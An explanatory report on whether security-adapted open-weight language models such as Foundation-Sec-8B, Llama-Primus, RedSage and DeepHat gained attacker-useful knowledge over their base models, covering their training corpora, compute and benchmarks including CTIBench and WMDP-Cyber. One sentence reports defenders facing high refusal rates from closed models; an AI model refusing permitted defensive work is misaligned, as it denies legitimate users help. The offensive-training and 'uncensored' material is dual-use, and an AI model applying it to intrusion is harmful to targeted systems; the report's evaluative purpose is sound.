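# Do security-adapted open language models know more that is useful to attackers than the models they were built from?

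## What is a security-adapted model, and what knowledge helps an attacker?

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, for anyone to download. Cisco, Trend Micro and others trained copies of it further on text about computer security and published the results under new names. Anyone can now give the original and a retrained copy the same test and compare their scores.

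The difference in score between a security-adapted model and the model it was built from estimates what the extra training added, but it doesn't show whether that helps attackers or defenders. An analyst deciding which of a company's servers to patch first and an intruder trying to get into one of them read much of the same material, so a higher score on a security exam could mean a better assistant for either.

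Llama 3.1 8B is an open-weight model, which means Meta published its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests or close accounts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that supervision and can also change it.

### From base to adapted model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting pretrained model does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on example requests with good answers, until it replies to requests instead of continuing them. Meta published both a pretrained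 and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the tuned version has "Instruct" in its name.

Continued pretraining, a popular way to add knowledge to a model, resumes next-word training on a large body of text from one field. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Trend Micro's models, cites research suggesting that models acquire knowledge mainly in pretraining, and that instruction tuning on new facts can lead them to produce fabricated information.

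The released model that a developer starts from is the base, and the model that comes out of the security training is the adapted model. The gain is the adapted model's score minus its base's score, on the same test under the same conditions. Four adapted models, or families of them, cover the main ways of doing this:

- Foundation-Sec-8B is the plain pretrained Llama 3.1 8B after continued pretraining by Cisco, which released it on 28 April 2025 with a model card, *Foundation-Sec-8B* (2025).
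- Llama-Primus is a family of models that Trend Micro presented in February 2025 and built from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
- RedSage, which Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues at Khalifa University, Bonn and Milan presented in *RedSage* (January 2026), starts from Alibaba's plain pretrained Qwen3-8B-Base and goes through both continued pretraining and instruction tuning.
- DeepHat, from the software company Kindo, began in December 2023 as WhiteRabbitNeo, according to Vann (2025), in *Introducing Whiterabbitneo V3*, and Kindo advertises the current version, on its page *Deep Hat v2*, as "uncensored".

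Measuring how much DeepHat gained over its base model requires knowing which version was tested, because the base has changed. The second version of WhiteRabbitNeo, as DeepHat was previously called, was built from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Kindo's model card for *DeepHat V1 7B* lists the base as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an Alibaba model for programming.

### Asking two models the same question

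A plain pretrained model does not follow instructions, so a tester has to show it what an answer looks like. The usual method is few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the real question and lets the model continue the pattern. Cisco's model card includes such a prompt. Each of the first five lines describes a famous vulnerability and ends with the number of its weakness type. The sixth line stops just before the number, and the model continues the pattern by supplying one.

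Instruction-tuned models often do worse with this format. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Cisco's paper on Foundation-Sec-8B, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe such models opening with a pleasantry ("Sure, here's the answer...") that interferes with automatic scoring. They therefore gave plain pretrained models five examples and gave instruction-tuned models only the question and a sentence or two on how to format the reply. This is a sensible way to get the best out of each model, but it means that two rows of the same results table may come from different prompts.

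Changing only the prompt can shift a model's score by an amount that matters, even though the model's knowledge stays the same. Yu and colleagues tested the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from study materials for CISSP, a professional security certification. It got 70.7% right when given five solved examples and asked to answer immediately, and 72.9% when given no examples but allowed to reason first.

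The base model needs to be chosen with the same care. Comparing Llama-Primus with plain Llama 3.1 8B would attribute the effects of Meta's instruction tuning to the security text. Security training can also damage that tuning. After continued pretraining, Llama-Primus-Base tended to complete text when it should have followed instructions. Trend Micro repaired this with a new round of instruction tuning, then blended the resulting model's parameters with those of the original Instruct model in a three-to-one ratio. RedSage's final version was instruction-tuned on general conversations as well as security ones, so comparing it with Qwen3-8B-Base measures more than security knowledge. Using the version of RedSage from just after continued pretraining isolates that knowledge better.

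### One vulnerability in four catalogues

Most security tests for language models draw on four public reference systems. A single flaw, long since patched, passes through all of them.

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. Much of what a program logs comes from outside, such as the name someone types into a login form. Because of a flaw, Log4j treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to look something up on another server, and it could load and run code from there. Anyone who could get such text into the log could take over the machine. According to the US health department, HHS, researchers at Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, the first known attack came on 1 December, a corrected version appeared on 5 December, and working attack code was on the public site GitHub by 9 December.

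CVE is the catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. The flaw known as Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228. Its entry lists the affected versions, what an attacker has to control to exploit the flaw, and what the attacker gains. It also records that version 2.15.0 switched the lookup off by default and version 2.16.0 removed it.

CWE sorts the mistakes that cause vulnerabilities into more than 900 categories, and Yu and colleagues point out that the differences between them are often subtle. Recorded Future's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021) lists three for Log4Shell: CWE-502 (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), CWE-917 (letting the program evaluate outside text as an expression) and CWE-400 (failing to limit the use of resources). Cisco's sample prompt gives only CWE-502. A test that accepts only that answer would mark a model wrong for giving either of the others. Some vulnerabilities have only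 one label. For Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* lists only CWE-125 (reading beyond the end of a block of memory).

CVSS scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. An assessor rates a fixed set of properties, such as whether an attack works over a network and what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and a formula converts the ratings into a base score. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* describes two optional groups of ratings that can modify the base score, one for circumstances that change over time and one for a particular organisation's environment. Log4Shell, which an attacker can exploit over a network without an account or any help from the victim, scores 10.0. The score also depends on the version of the formula. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute,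 shows Heartbleed at 5.0, "medium", under version 2 and at 7.5, "high", under version 3.

MITRE ATT&CK, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains, catalogues what attackers do, regardless of which flaw they use. In *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities CVE-2021-44228*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, links Log4Shell to technique T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application. MITRE's definition, which AWS's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* reproduces, covers attempts to use a weakness in an internet-facing system to gain initial access to a network. The Center also lists what may follow, including T1496, Resource Hijacking, and T1486, Data Encrypted for Impact, the technique behind ransomware. Linking a flaw to a technique takes judgement. In *Using MITRE ATT&CK® to Describe Vulnerabilities*, the Center assigns no exploitation technique to general errors in handling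 credentials, because attackers can exploit them in too many ways.

### Three classes of knowledge

Security knowledge falls roughly into three classes, according to who gains from having it.

Defensive analysis means classifying, scoring, explaining or prioritising threats to protect systems. For example, a defender might read the description of the Log4Shell vulnerability and conclude that it should be at the top of the patching list. Reference knowledge consists of facts that both attackers and defenders look up, such as that the remote-login service SSH normally listens on port 22, or that the code T1190 stands for attacks on public-facing applications. Offense-relevant knowledge helps someone find, exploit or move through systems without permission. A harmless example is that intruders commonly begin by scanning a network to see which services respond, and that the free program nmap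 can do this.

Reference knowledge needs its own class because counting it as either offensive or defensive would settle the question in advance. Every introductory security course would look dangerous if this knowledge counted as offensive, but counting it as defensive could hide the fact that a model had learned much of an attacker's vocabulary.

People have good reason to disagree about which knowledge helps an attacker, because defenders can need the same knowledge. Scoring a flaw's severity is defensive work, but Yu and colleagues explain that a model must first infer how someone might exploit the flaw. Administrators use Nmap to check their own company's networks, and intruders use it too. In its model card, Cisco recommends Foundation-Sec-8B for "generating red-team attack plans" (a red team attacks an organisation with its consent to find weaknesses). Cisco rules out attack plans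 that target specific organisations, and exploitation techniques "without legitimate security research purposes". But a red team's plan does target a specific organisation, and it might match a criminal's plan word for word. The difference is that the red team has permission, and Cisco concedes on the same card that the model cannot verify who its users are or what they intend.

OpenAI has tried to restrict access by user instead of by topic. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading closed models, and that in August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. A company that runs its own model can vet its users, but publishers of open weights lose that option at release, so what they add to the model matters more.

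### Knowing, being willing, being able

Tests of attack skills can measure what a model knows, what it is willing to do or what it is able to do. A model that correctly says which versions of Log4j are vulnerable may still refuse to help a user exploit one of them. It may also fail to break into a test server running an old version, even when attached software executes its commands. This report uses "knowing", "being willing" and "being able" as shorthand for these observable results, without making any claim about a mind.

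Confusing knowledge with willingness to answer can make a model appear to have learned something when it has not. When Suryanto and colleagues give multiple-choice questions to plain pretrained models, the scoring program picks the option the model rates most probable, so the model cannot refuse. Instruction-tuned models have to write out their answers, and a refusal counts as a mistake. Training such a model to stop refusing may therefore raise its score even if it has learned no new facts. Kindo's term "uncensored" describes willingness, but a buyer could easily take it as a claim about knowledge.

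Ability requires more than knowledge and compliance. An attack takes many steps, some of which fail, and the attacker has to notice the failure and try something else. Foundation-Sec-8B cannot reach other systems or scan a network by itself, as Cisco notes, so someone would first have to connect it to tools. Testers measure ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model sends commands to a target machine, reads the output and continues until it finds a hidden piece of text or runs out of attempts. Suryanto and colleagues treat these exercises separately from the question-and-answer tests they compare with their own. Kassianik and colleagues left out CyberSecEval 3, a Meta test suite that includes autonomous attacks, saying they wanted to measure knowledge. Neither team's question-and-answer scores can show whether a model could break into a system.

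### Points and percent

Developers report gains either in percentage points or as a percentage of the base model's score, and the two are easy to confuse. On the CTIBench task that asks for the CWE type behind a vulnerability, Foundation-Sec-8B got 72.0% right and its base model 63.0%, a gain of 9.0 percentage points. Kassianik and colleagues correctly report the same gain as 14.29%, because they divide it by the base model's score (9.0 ÷ 63.0 ≈ 0.143). The same gain in points gives a larger relative figure when the base score is lower. For example, a rise from 30% to 39% is also nine points, but it is a relative gain of 30%.

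Composite scores widen the gap further. Trend Micro's headline result is that continued pretraining improved Llama-Primus-Base by 15.88%. Yu and colleagues calculated this from a total that adds the scores on six tests and subtracts the average error in predicted CVSS scores on a seventh. The total rose from 2.29 to 2.66. About half of that rise came from a smaller error, and subtracting the initial error of 1.27 also made the percentage larger by lowering the starting total. Without the seventh test, the combined score rose by 5.2%, an average of about three points per test.

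## What were the adapted models trained on?

Trend Micro's hand-picked corpus consists mostly of vulnerability records and security companies' web pages, and little of it explains how to carry out attacks. RedSage's developers deliberately added hacking tutorials and penetration-testing notes, but these make up only about 0.3% of the text in its continued pretraining. Cisco has not released the text it trained Foundation-Sec-8B on, so outsiders must rely on its developers' description. All three additions were tiny compared with the base models' original training data.

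### What the base models had already read

Developers count text in tokens, which are words or word fragments that average about four characters in English. Meta's paper on its models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text: roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% languages other than English. It does not list security as a separate category. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which grades what developers disclose about pretraining, gives Llama 3.1 a zero for the subject make-up of its data because those four categories are too broad to count as a breakdown.

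Nobody outside Meta can tell how much security text Llama 3.1 8B was trained on before Cisco or Trend Micro adapted it. It was probably a lot in absolute terms, because the CVE and ATT&CK catalogues are public and Meta used web text from up to the end of 2023. Some of the text the security companies added must have repeated Meta's training data, and only text about later vulnerabilities was certain to be new.

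Meta also removed websites that it ranked as harmful under its safety standards. It doesn't say whether those standards covered hacking sites. If they did, later security training could put back material that Meta had removed.

### Foundation-Sec-8B: a large crawl that nobody else can inspect

Cisco started with a list of security websites and a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows the links on them. The crawler followed links only from pages that looked relevant to security. Cisco wrote separate programs for sources it already knew to be good and for sites that are hard to crawl. The crawler and these programs gathered more than 4 TiB of raw data.

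Kassianik and colleagues then filtered for relevance in two steps. They first kept any document containing at least one of about 800 security terms, which caught most of the relevant text but also let in a lot of irrelevant text. They then trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents, half of which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had labelled as related to cybersecurity and half as unrelated. On documents held back for testing, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924. F1 combines the share of accepted documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that are accepted, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

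That is a good score, but the classifier only had to recognise pages about cybersecurity, which include both pages on how to exploit a flaw and pages on how to patch it. Kassianik and colleagues describe removing irrelevant pages, low-quality files, duplicate paragraphs and personal information, but they don't mention removing attack instructions.

Separating attack from defence page by page would have been difficult anyway. For example, the technical report reproduces an ATT&CK page about intruders who collect passwords from the memory of a Linux machine, which explains both where they look and how a defender can detect them. Standard filters for text quality rejected this page and others from the CVE and ATT&CK databases because they are full of code and abbreviations, so Cisco dropped most of those filters. It had already decided against FineWeb, a popular cleaned collection of web text,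 partly because FineWeb's test for English would exclude CVE descriptions.

Just under 25 GiB of clean text remained, about 0.6% of the raw data. Cisco then made good text on tactics, techniques and procedures (the industry's term for how attackers work) appear more often in training. The final corpus held 5.1 billion tokens, with 99% used for training and 1% kept for testing. That count was taken after the extra weighting, so it presumably includes repeated text, and the amount of distinct text would be smaller.

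The extra weighting is the clearest sign that Cisco wanted its model to know about attackers, though not necessarily how to carry out attacks. Much writing on tactics and techniques consists of ATT&CK entries and incident reports, which describe an intruder's steps so that defenders can recognise them. Kassianik and colleagues don't say which sources they favoured or by how much.

The corpus is reasonably certain to include CVE and ATT&CK pages, since Cisco changed its filters to keep them. Cisco's model card also lists threat intelligence reports, incident response documentation and security standards, all from public web sources, with a cutoff of 10 April 2025. That adds more than a year of vulnerabilities too recent to appear in Llama 3.1's training data. Some exploitation tutorials probably got in as well, because they are common on security websites and nothing in the classifier's criteria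 would exclude them. Their share could be a tenth of a percent or ten percent, and Cisco has published nothing that narrows the range.

Kindo has disclosed even less about DeepHat. Suryanto and colleagues list it as trained on more than a million questions and answers, with no continued pretraining and no public data.

### Llama-Primus: half the curated text is vulnerability records

Trend Micro published its training data. The curated part, Primus-Seed, has 190.9 million tokens, which Yu and colleagues break down by source.

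| Text in Primus-Seed | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records | 98.0 | 51.3% |
| Security companies' websites | 65.8 | 34.5% |
| Security blogs and news | 9.8 | 5.1% |
| Wikipedia articles on security | 9.6 | 5.0% |
| Security books | 2.9 | 1.5% |
| MITRE's catalogues | 2.4 | 1.3% |
| Descriptions of malware | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| Threat reports and profiles of attackers, campaigns and tools | 1.1 | 0.6% |

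The 559,054 vulnerability records average 175 tokens, which is enough for a short description of a product's flaw but not for a working exploit. The company websites include product descriptions, company profiles and answers to customers' questions.

Some of the data sounds more worrying because Trend Micro's threat experts collected it from underground forums, where criminals discuss their work, and from honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what intruders do to them. The table sorts text by subject, not origin, so it gives no figure for either source, but together they probably make up at most 1.3% of Primus-Seed, or 2.4 million tokens. That is the total for everything the experts collected apart from vulnerability records, and it also includes material from government advisories and public databases.

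Most of the corpus came from FineWeb, the collection that Cisco rejected. Trend Micro trained a small classifier to tell Primus-Seed documents from random web pages and used it to score every page in FineWeb from 0 to 1. It then had GPT-4o check samples of 50 pages at different scores. Fewer than half of the pages scoring below 0.003 were about security, so Trend Micro discarded pages below that score. This left 15.3 billion tokens, or 2.57 billion after duplicates were removed.

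A threshold that low lets in pages only loosely connected to security. The classifier learned what a security document looks like from Primus-Seed, and 83% of the documents in Primus-Seed are vulnerability records, so it probably favoured pages that resemble them. Yu and colleagues do not report how much of the web text explains attacks, but the text is public, so someone could measure it.

Trend Micro combined the two parts, 2.76 billion tokens in total, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them for two complete passes. The run took 30 hours on 32 Nvidia H200 processors. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, was 0.000001, or 1/300 of Meta's peak rate when pretraining the 8B model.

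The instruction tuning that followed used only 835 examples. Of these, 339 were general conversations, and the other 496 asked for work that a company's security team does:

- explaining an alert
- answering questions about a security document
- analysing a suspicious command
- writing a query to search for security events
- fixing an insecure cloud configuration

None of these tasks requires the model to attack anything. Trend Micro also trained a reasoning version on worked answers to CTIBench questions, so CTIBench isn't a fair test of that version.

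### Merging the model with its own base

After the new round of instruction tuning, Trend Micro's model still scored lower than Meta's original on MT-Bench, at 7.91 against 8.35. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the helpfulness of a model's conversation from 1 to 10. Because of this gap, Trend Micro blended the two models using a technique called model merging, which needs no further training.

Merging is possible here because the two models have the same structure and a common ancestor, so every parameter in one has a counterpart in the other. Suppose a parameter is 0.20 in Meta's Instruct model and 0.24 in Trend Micro's. A simple weighted average with three parts Trend Micro to one part Meta gives 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.23. Repeating this for all eight billion parameters produces a model three quarters of the way from Meta's to Trend Micro's.

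Yu and colleagues used DARE-TIES, a refinement of this average. DARE takes the differences between each model and a shared starting point, discards a random portion of them and enlarges the rest to compensate. Where training raised a parameter in one model and lowered it in the other, averaging would partly cancel the changes, so TIES keeps only the direction with the larger total change.

Yu and colleagues tried mixtures from 50% to 100% Trend Micro's model, in steps of five percentage points, and kept the one with the best combined score, weighted 70% on security tests and 30% on MT-Bench. At the chosen ratio of three to one, the merged model recovered to 8.29 on MT-Bench and kept most of its security gain. Merging makes it harder to tell what the model learned from the security text, because a quarter of the mixture is a model that was not trained on that text. Llama-Primus-Base, from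 before the tuning and the merge, is the better model to compare with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on knowledge.

### RedSage: hacking tutorials by design

RedSage's pretraining also began with FineWeb. Suryanto and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from Reddit, StackExchange and arXiv that already carried topic labels, and used it to pick out 89.8 billion tokens of security text. They mixed in general educational text equal to 30% of that amount, to keep the model from getting worse on other subjects, and removed duplicates. They lacked the resources to train on everything that remained, so they used only the most recent quarter of the documents, 11.7 billion tokens. Those tokens therefore include a good deal of text unrelated to security.

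After the web text, Suryanto and colleagues trained their model on two curated collections. The larger has 700 million tokens, mostly from computing tutorials and internet standards, with some vulnerability records and security news. It also reuses part of Primus-Seed. The smaller, RedSage-Seed, has 149.8 million tokens, which they sorted into knowledge, skills and tools, choosing to cover only offensive skills.

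The offensive material comes to 37.8 million tokens, a quarter of RedSage-Seed:

- 19.3 million tokens of articles from a site of ethical hacking tutorials
- 11.0 million tokens of write-ups of capture-the-flag exercises
- 4.4 million tokens of tutorials from Null Byte, another hacking site
- 3.1 million tokens of short "offensive tricks"

This category's sources also include a public collection of payloads, which are the inputs or code that an attacker sends to exploit a flaw. The tools category adds 6.3 million tokens of documentation for Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with several hundred programs for testing and attacking networks.

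Most of this material is offense-relevant knowledge by any definition, because it explains step by step how to get into a system, whereas a CVE entry only records that a vulnerability exists. None of it is secret, since the tutorials are free to read and security students work through the same write-ups.

Text on offensive security made up only 0.3% of RedSage's continued pretraining, or 37.8 million of about 12.55 billion tokens. But it came in the last stage, where it was 4.4% of the text, and a model tends to retain recent training better than early training.

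Offensive material played a bigger part in the instruction tuning. Suryanto and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, to turn RedSage-Seed into 266,180 conversations between a user and an expert assistant. They instructed the model to cover the phases of a penetration test (an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses), including exploitation, what an intruder does afterwards, and mitigation. About 38,900 of the conversations, or 15%, came from the offensive sources. RedSage was therefore trained to answer questions about attacks, whereas Llama-Primus's tuning set contains no such questions. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge "an inherent risk of misuse" from the model's offensive knowledge.

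### How much training was added

A common rule estimates the arithmetic needed to train a model as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The result is in floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications. The six comes from counting the work per parameter for each token: about two operations to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

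6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

For Foundation-Sec-8B, assuming a single pass through the text, the added compute is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

Cisco's addition was therefore equal to about 0.034% of the text used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B. The proportions for the other two recipes are almost the same. RedSage used more text, but its base model, Qwen3-8B, was also pretrained on more, 36 trillion tokens according to *UberWeb*.

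| | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama-Primus-Base | RedSage-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Text added (billion tokens) | 5.1 | 2.76 | 12.55 |
| Passes through the text | undisclosed (1 assumed) | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | undisclosed | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Processor time | undisclosed | 960 hours (H200) | about 3,500 hours (A100) |
| Added compute (operations) | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
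| Added compute relative to base | 0.034% | 0.037% | 0.035% |

These are rough estimates. If Cisco made two passes over its text, its figure doubles. The table also leaves out the work of collecting and cleaning the text, and instruction tuning, which took about another 500 processor-hours for RedSage.

This kind of training is cheap. At an illustrative price of $3 per processor-hour, Trend Micro's continued pretraining would cost about $2,900. The obstacle to training a model with more attack knowledge is getting the text, but RedSage's sources show that much of it is free online. Kassianik and colleagues similarly defend releasing their model by arguing that serious attackers already have the computers and data to train their own.

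### Why a small addition can change some skills more than others

Foundation-Sec-8B had only 0.034% more training than the model it was built from, but that raised its score on matching vulnerabilities to their CWE types by nine points. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by 2.4 points.

Part of the explanation is that Trend Micro's corpus concentrates on one subject. If Meta's 15 trillion tokens included each of Trend Micro's 559,054 vulnerability records once, the records would make up 0.00065% of the text. They make up 3.5% of Trend Micro's corpus, a share more than 5,000 times as large. General ability depends on thousands of subjects, and a few billion tokens about one of them cannot add much to a model's knowledge of the rest.

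Labelling is also a narrow skill. The base model may well have learned what reading past the end of a block of memory means, and still not reliably connect it with "CWE-125". Connecting a familiar idea to an official code takes far less learning than acquiring the idea. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) cite fine-tuning research in which adaptation often exposed or redirected knowledge that a model already had. They built their own security models around this view. They took a compact set of vulnerability records, catalogues, detection rules and defensive guidance, rather than billions of tokens from the web, and had another model rewrite it as paraphrases, textbook chapters, and questions and answers. Some of the rewritten texts explain why a vulnerability has its CWE type or CVSS score, which is close to what the models are tested on.

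Meta found something similar in mathematics. Adding the practice questions from two maths tests at the end of pretraining raised an 8B model's scores on new questions from the same tests by 24.0% and 6.4%, but made almost no difference to a model with 405 billion parameters. Small models may gain more from this kind of focused training, so the gains of an 8B security model may not carry over to a much larger one. Yu and colleagues say the same of their own results.

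The security experiments only partly fit this account. When Trend Micro trained on Primus-Seed alone, which includes half a million vulnerability records, weakness labelling improved by only about two points. The filtered web text improved it much more. For RedSage, the curated text had the larger effect. The Primus-Seed run was short and used a very low learning rate, so it may not have changed the model much, but neither team isolated the cause of the difference.

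If concentration and repetition explain most of the labelling gains, the hacking tutorials should have a weaker effect per token than the vulnerability records. The records repeat one pattern hundreds of thousands of times, while each write-up of a break-in describes a different machine and a different series of steps. Learning to apply those steps to a new target is also much harder than learning a code.

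## What do the benchmarks ask, and which test knowledge an attacker needs?

Most of the tests that developers run on security-adapted models cover labels and facts that defenders use every day. Only WMDP-Cyber and the parts of RedSage-Bench on offensive skills and hacking tools mainly test knowledge that would help an attacker. A model could therefore improve a great deal on the usual tests without learning anything about breaking into systems, and those tests could also miss large gains in that knowledge.

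A test's questions are a more reliable guide than its name to the kind of knowledge it measures. For a single question, the reader can work out what someone could do with the right answer that they couldn't do before.

### CTIBench: labels for known flaws and known attacks

Cisco, Trend Micro and the RedSage team all use CTIBench, a 2024 benchmark. It has 5,610 questions, according to Suryanto and colleagues, and covers five tasks: multiple choice, root cause mapping, severity prediction, attack technique extraction, and naming the group behind an attack.

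The multiple-choice task has 2,500 questions. Kassianik and colleagues say its sources include ATT&CK, guides from the US standards agency NIST, the European privacy law GDPR, and STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat data. Attackers and defenders can look all of this up, so it is reference knowledge.

In root cause mapping, the model is given the description of a CVE and must give the CWE label of the mistake behind it. Cisco's report on the instruction-tuned version of its model, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), includes a sample question about the Tenda AX1803, a home router. According to the description, one version of the router's software has a "stack overflow" in the getIptvInfo function, and the iptv.city.vlan setting triggers it.

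The stack is the memory where a running function keeps its temporary data. The function has probably set aside a fixed amount of space for the setting and failed to check that the incoming text fits. Text that is too long then overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This points to CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow. CWE-787, writing outside the intended memory, also fits, because CWE-121 is a special case of it. CWE-120, copying data without checking its size, fits too. Kassianik and colleagues say each description has exactly one correct label. A model therefore needs to know both what went wrong and which label the cataloguers tend to choose.

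An attacker would gain almost nothing from the answer. The public description already gives the product, the version, the function, the setting and the type of mistake, and "CWE-121" is only the code for "stack overflow". The attacker would still have to work out how to reach the setting and use the overflow to take control of the router, and the test covers neither step. The labels are more useful to defenders, who can use them to track which mistakes keep recurring in a company's products, so root cause mapping counts as defensive analysis.

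The task overlaps somewhat with attack skills. Anyone searching for new flaws has to recognise the same types of mistake, and some CVE descriptions are vaguer than this one, so the model has to infer the mistake from its effects. But a person searching for flaws works from program code, which has no label such as "stack overflow" to identify the error.

Severity prediction uses 1,000 CVE descriptions. For each one, the model rates the eight properties that determine its CVSS base score. One describes a flaw in the part of Linux that lets devices connected by an HDMI cable control each other. It includes the affected versions and files but not whether an attacker would need access to the machine, so the model has to infer this from what the software does.

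CTIBench calculates a score from the model's ratings and reports the average distance from the official score. It leaves out replies that aren't valid ratings. Weerawardhena and colleagues count an invalid reply as an error of 10, and convert the result so that higher is better:

score = 1 − (average error ÷ 10)

This conversion gives weak predictions high scores. Suppose three flaws have official scores of 5.0, 7.5 and 9.8, and a model rates all of them 7.5. Its errors are 2.5, 0 and 2.3, an average of 1.6, so it scores 0.84 without distinguishing between the flaws.

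Severity prediction is the CTIBench task closest to an attacker's reasoning, because the model has to work out what an attack would require. An attacker might gain a little from a prediction about a flaw that nobody has scored yet. But the main use of a severity score is to decide what to patch first, so this is defensive analysis too.

In attack technique extraction, the model reads a description of an incident and lists the codes of the ATT&CK techniques used. If intruders got in through a company's public website and encrypted its files, the correct codes are T1190 and T1486. A model that answers T1190 and T1496 has found one of the two techniques, and one of its two answers is right, so its F1 score is 0.5. This is defensive analysis, because the attack is over, the description already explains it, and the codes help defenders compare incidents and check which techniques they can detect.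 Naming the group responsible is also defensive analysis.

The published results for Foundation-Sec-8B and RedSage leave out technique extraction. Kassianik and colleagues explain that most CTIBench tasks need a model that follows instructions consistently.

### Exam questions

Most of the other common tests resemble a written exam. Cisco's sample multiple-choice prompt asks which of confidentiality, availability, correctness and integrity is not a classic security property. (The answer is correctness.)

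- CyberMetric has 10,000 questions, which GPT-3.5 wrote from standards, research papers and books. Developers use a version with 500 questions because human experts checked those. Kassianik and colleagues say that the larger versions add only questions without that check.
- SecBench has 47,910 questions in Chinese and English, many of them from a contest in which experts competed to write good ones. Cisco uses only the English multiple-choice questions, of which there are about 600.
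- SecEval has more than 2,000 questions, which GPT-4 wrote from textbooks, official documentation and standards. Penetration testing is one of its nine subjects.
- SECURE has 4,072 questions about industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. Its authors built it from ATT&CK, CWE, CVE and official security advisories, and corrected or removed flawed questions by hand.
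- The computer security part of MMLU has only about 100 questions, so each is worth about a percentage point. Cisco left it out of its first report for this reason.
- Trend Micro also used the CISSP questions, which cover subjects from risk management to software development.

All of these benchmarks mainly test reference knowledge. A few of their subjects, such as penetration testing in SecEval and reverse engineering in CyberMetric, are closer to an attacker's work. But developers usually report one score for the whole test, which mixes those questions with others on cryptography or risk management. A rise in that score can't show which subject improved.

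Kassianik and colleagues also left out SecEval and SECURE, because models of very different sizes got similar scores on them. A test like that has little room to show a gain. Cisco's later report still uses SecEval.

Multiple choice also makes gains look smaller than they are. With four options, guessing gets about 25% right. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

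*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

If *k* rises from 60% to 70%, the score rises by only 7.5 points, from 70% to 77.5%. Root cause mapping has more than 900 possible labels, so a random guess is almost never right, and the same increase in knowledge would raise the score by nearly ten points.

### WMDP-Cyber: questions written with attackers in mind

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a public test meant to measure knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and to evaluate methods for removing that knowledge from models. Academics and technical consultants wrote the four-option questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

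For cybersecurity, they began with the stages of an attack and wrote questions that an attacker might face at each one. Their paper gives a breakdown of 2,225 questions, but the version in general use has 1,987.

| Stage | What the questions cover | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | General knowledge | 295 | 13.3% |
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information about a target | 21 | 0.9% |
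| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | Finding flaws in code and data, and writing very simple exploits | 1,455 | 65.4% |
| Exploitation | Using tools such as Metasploit, which launches ready-made exploits | 272 | 12.2% |
| Post-exploitation | Using tools such as Cobalt Strike to keep control of a machine | 182 | 8.2% |

Li and colleagues focused on finding flaws and writing exploits because this is often the hardest part of an attack. It may take skilled people years when the target is valuable, but once someone has packaged the exploit into a tool, people with much less skill can use it.

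A public test of the most dangerous knowledge would itself have helped attackers. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge related to it in one of three ways:

- A precursor is something a person has to learn first. For example, people who look for new flaws often need reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.
- A neighbour belongs to the same subject as the dangerous knowledge but is less sensitive.
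- A component is one part of a weapon. A cyberweapon needs a way to spread, a trigger and a payload that does the damage, and a question can cover one of these without explaining how to build the whole.

They aimed for moderately dangerous knowledge, so they excluded harmless facts, such as that ransomware is a type of malware, and anything as dangerous as how to attack a power grid. They also preferred components mainly useful for attack, since removing defensive knowledge from a model would hurt its legitimate users.

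According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low on these questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working attack. They checked whether the public questions were a good stand-in for more dangerous ones by using 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive. All 122 were about biology, so the check provides little evidence about the cybersecurity questions.

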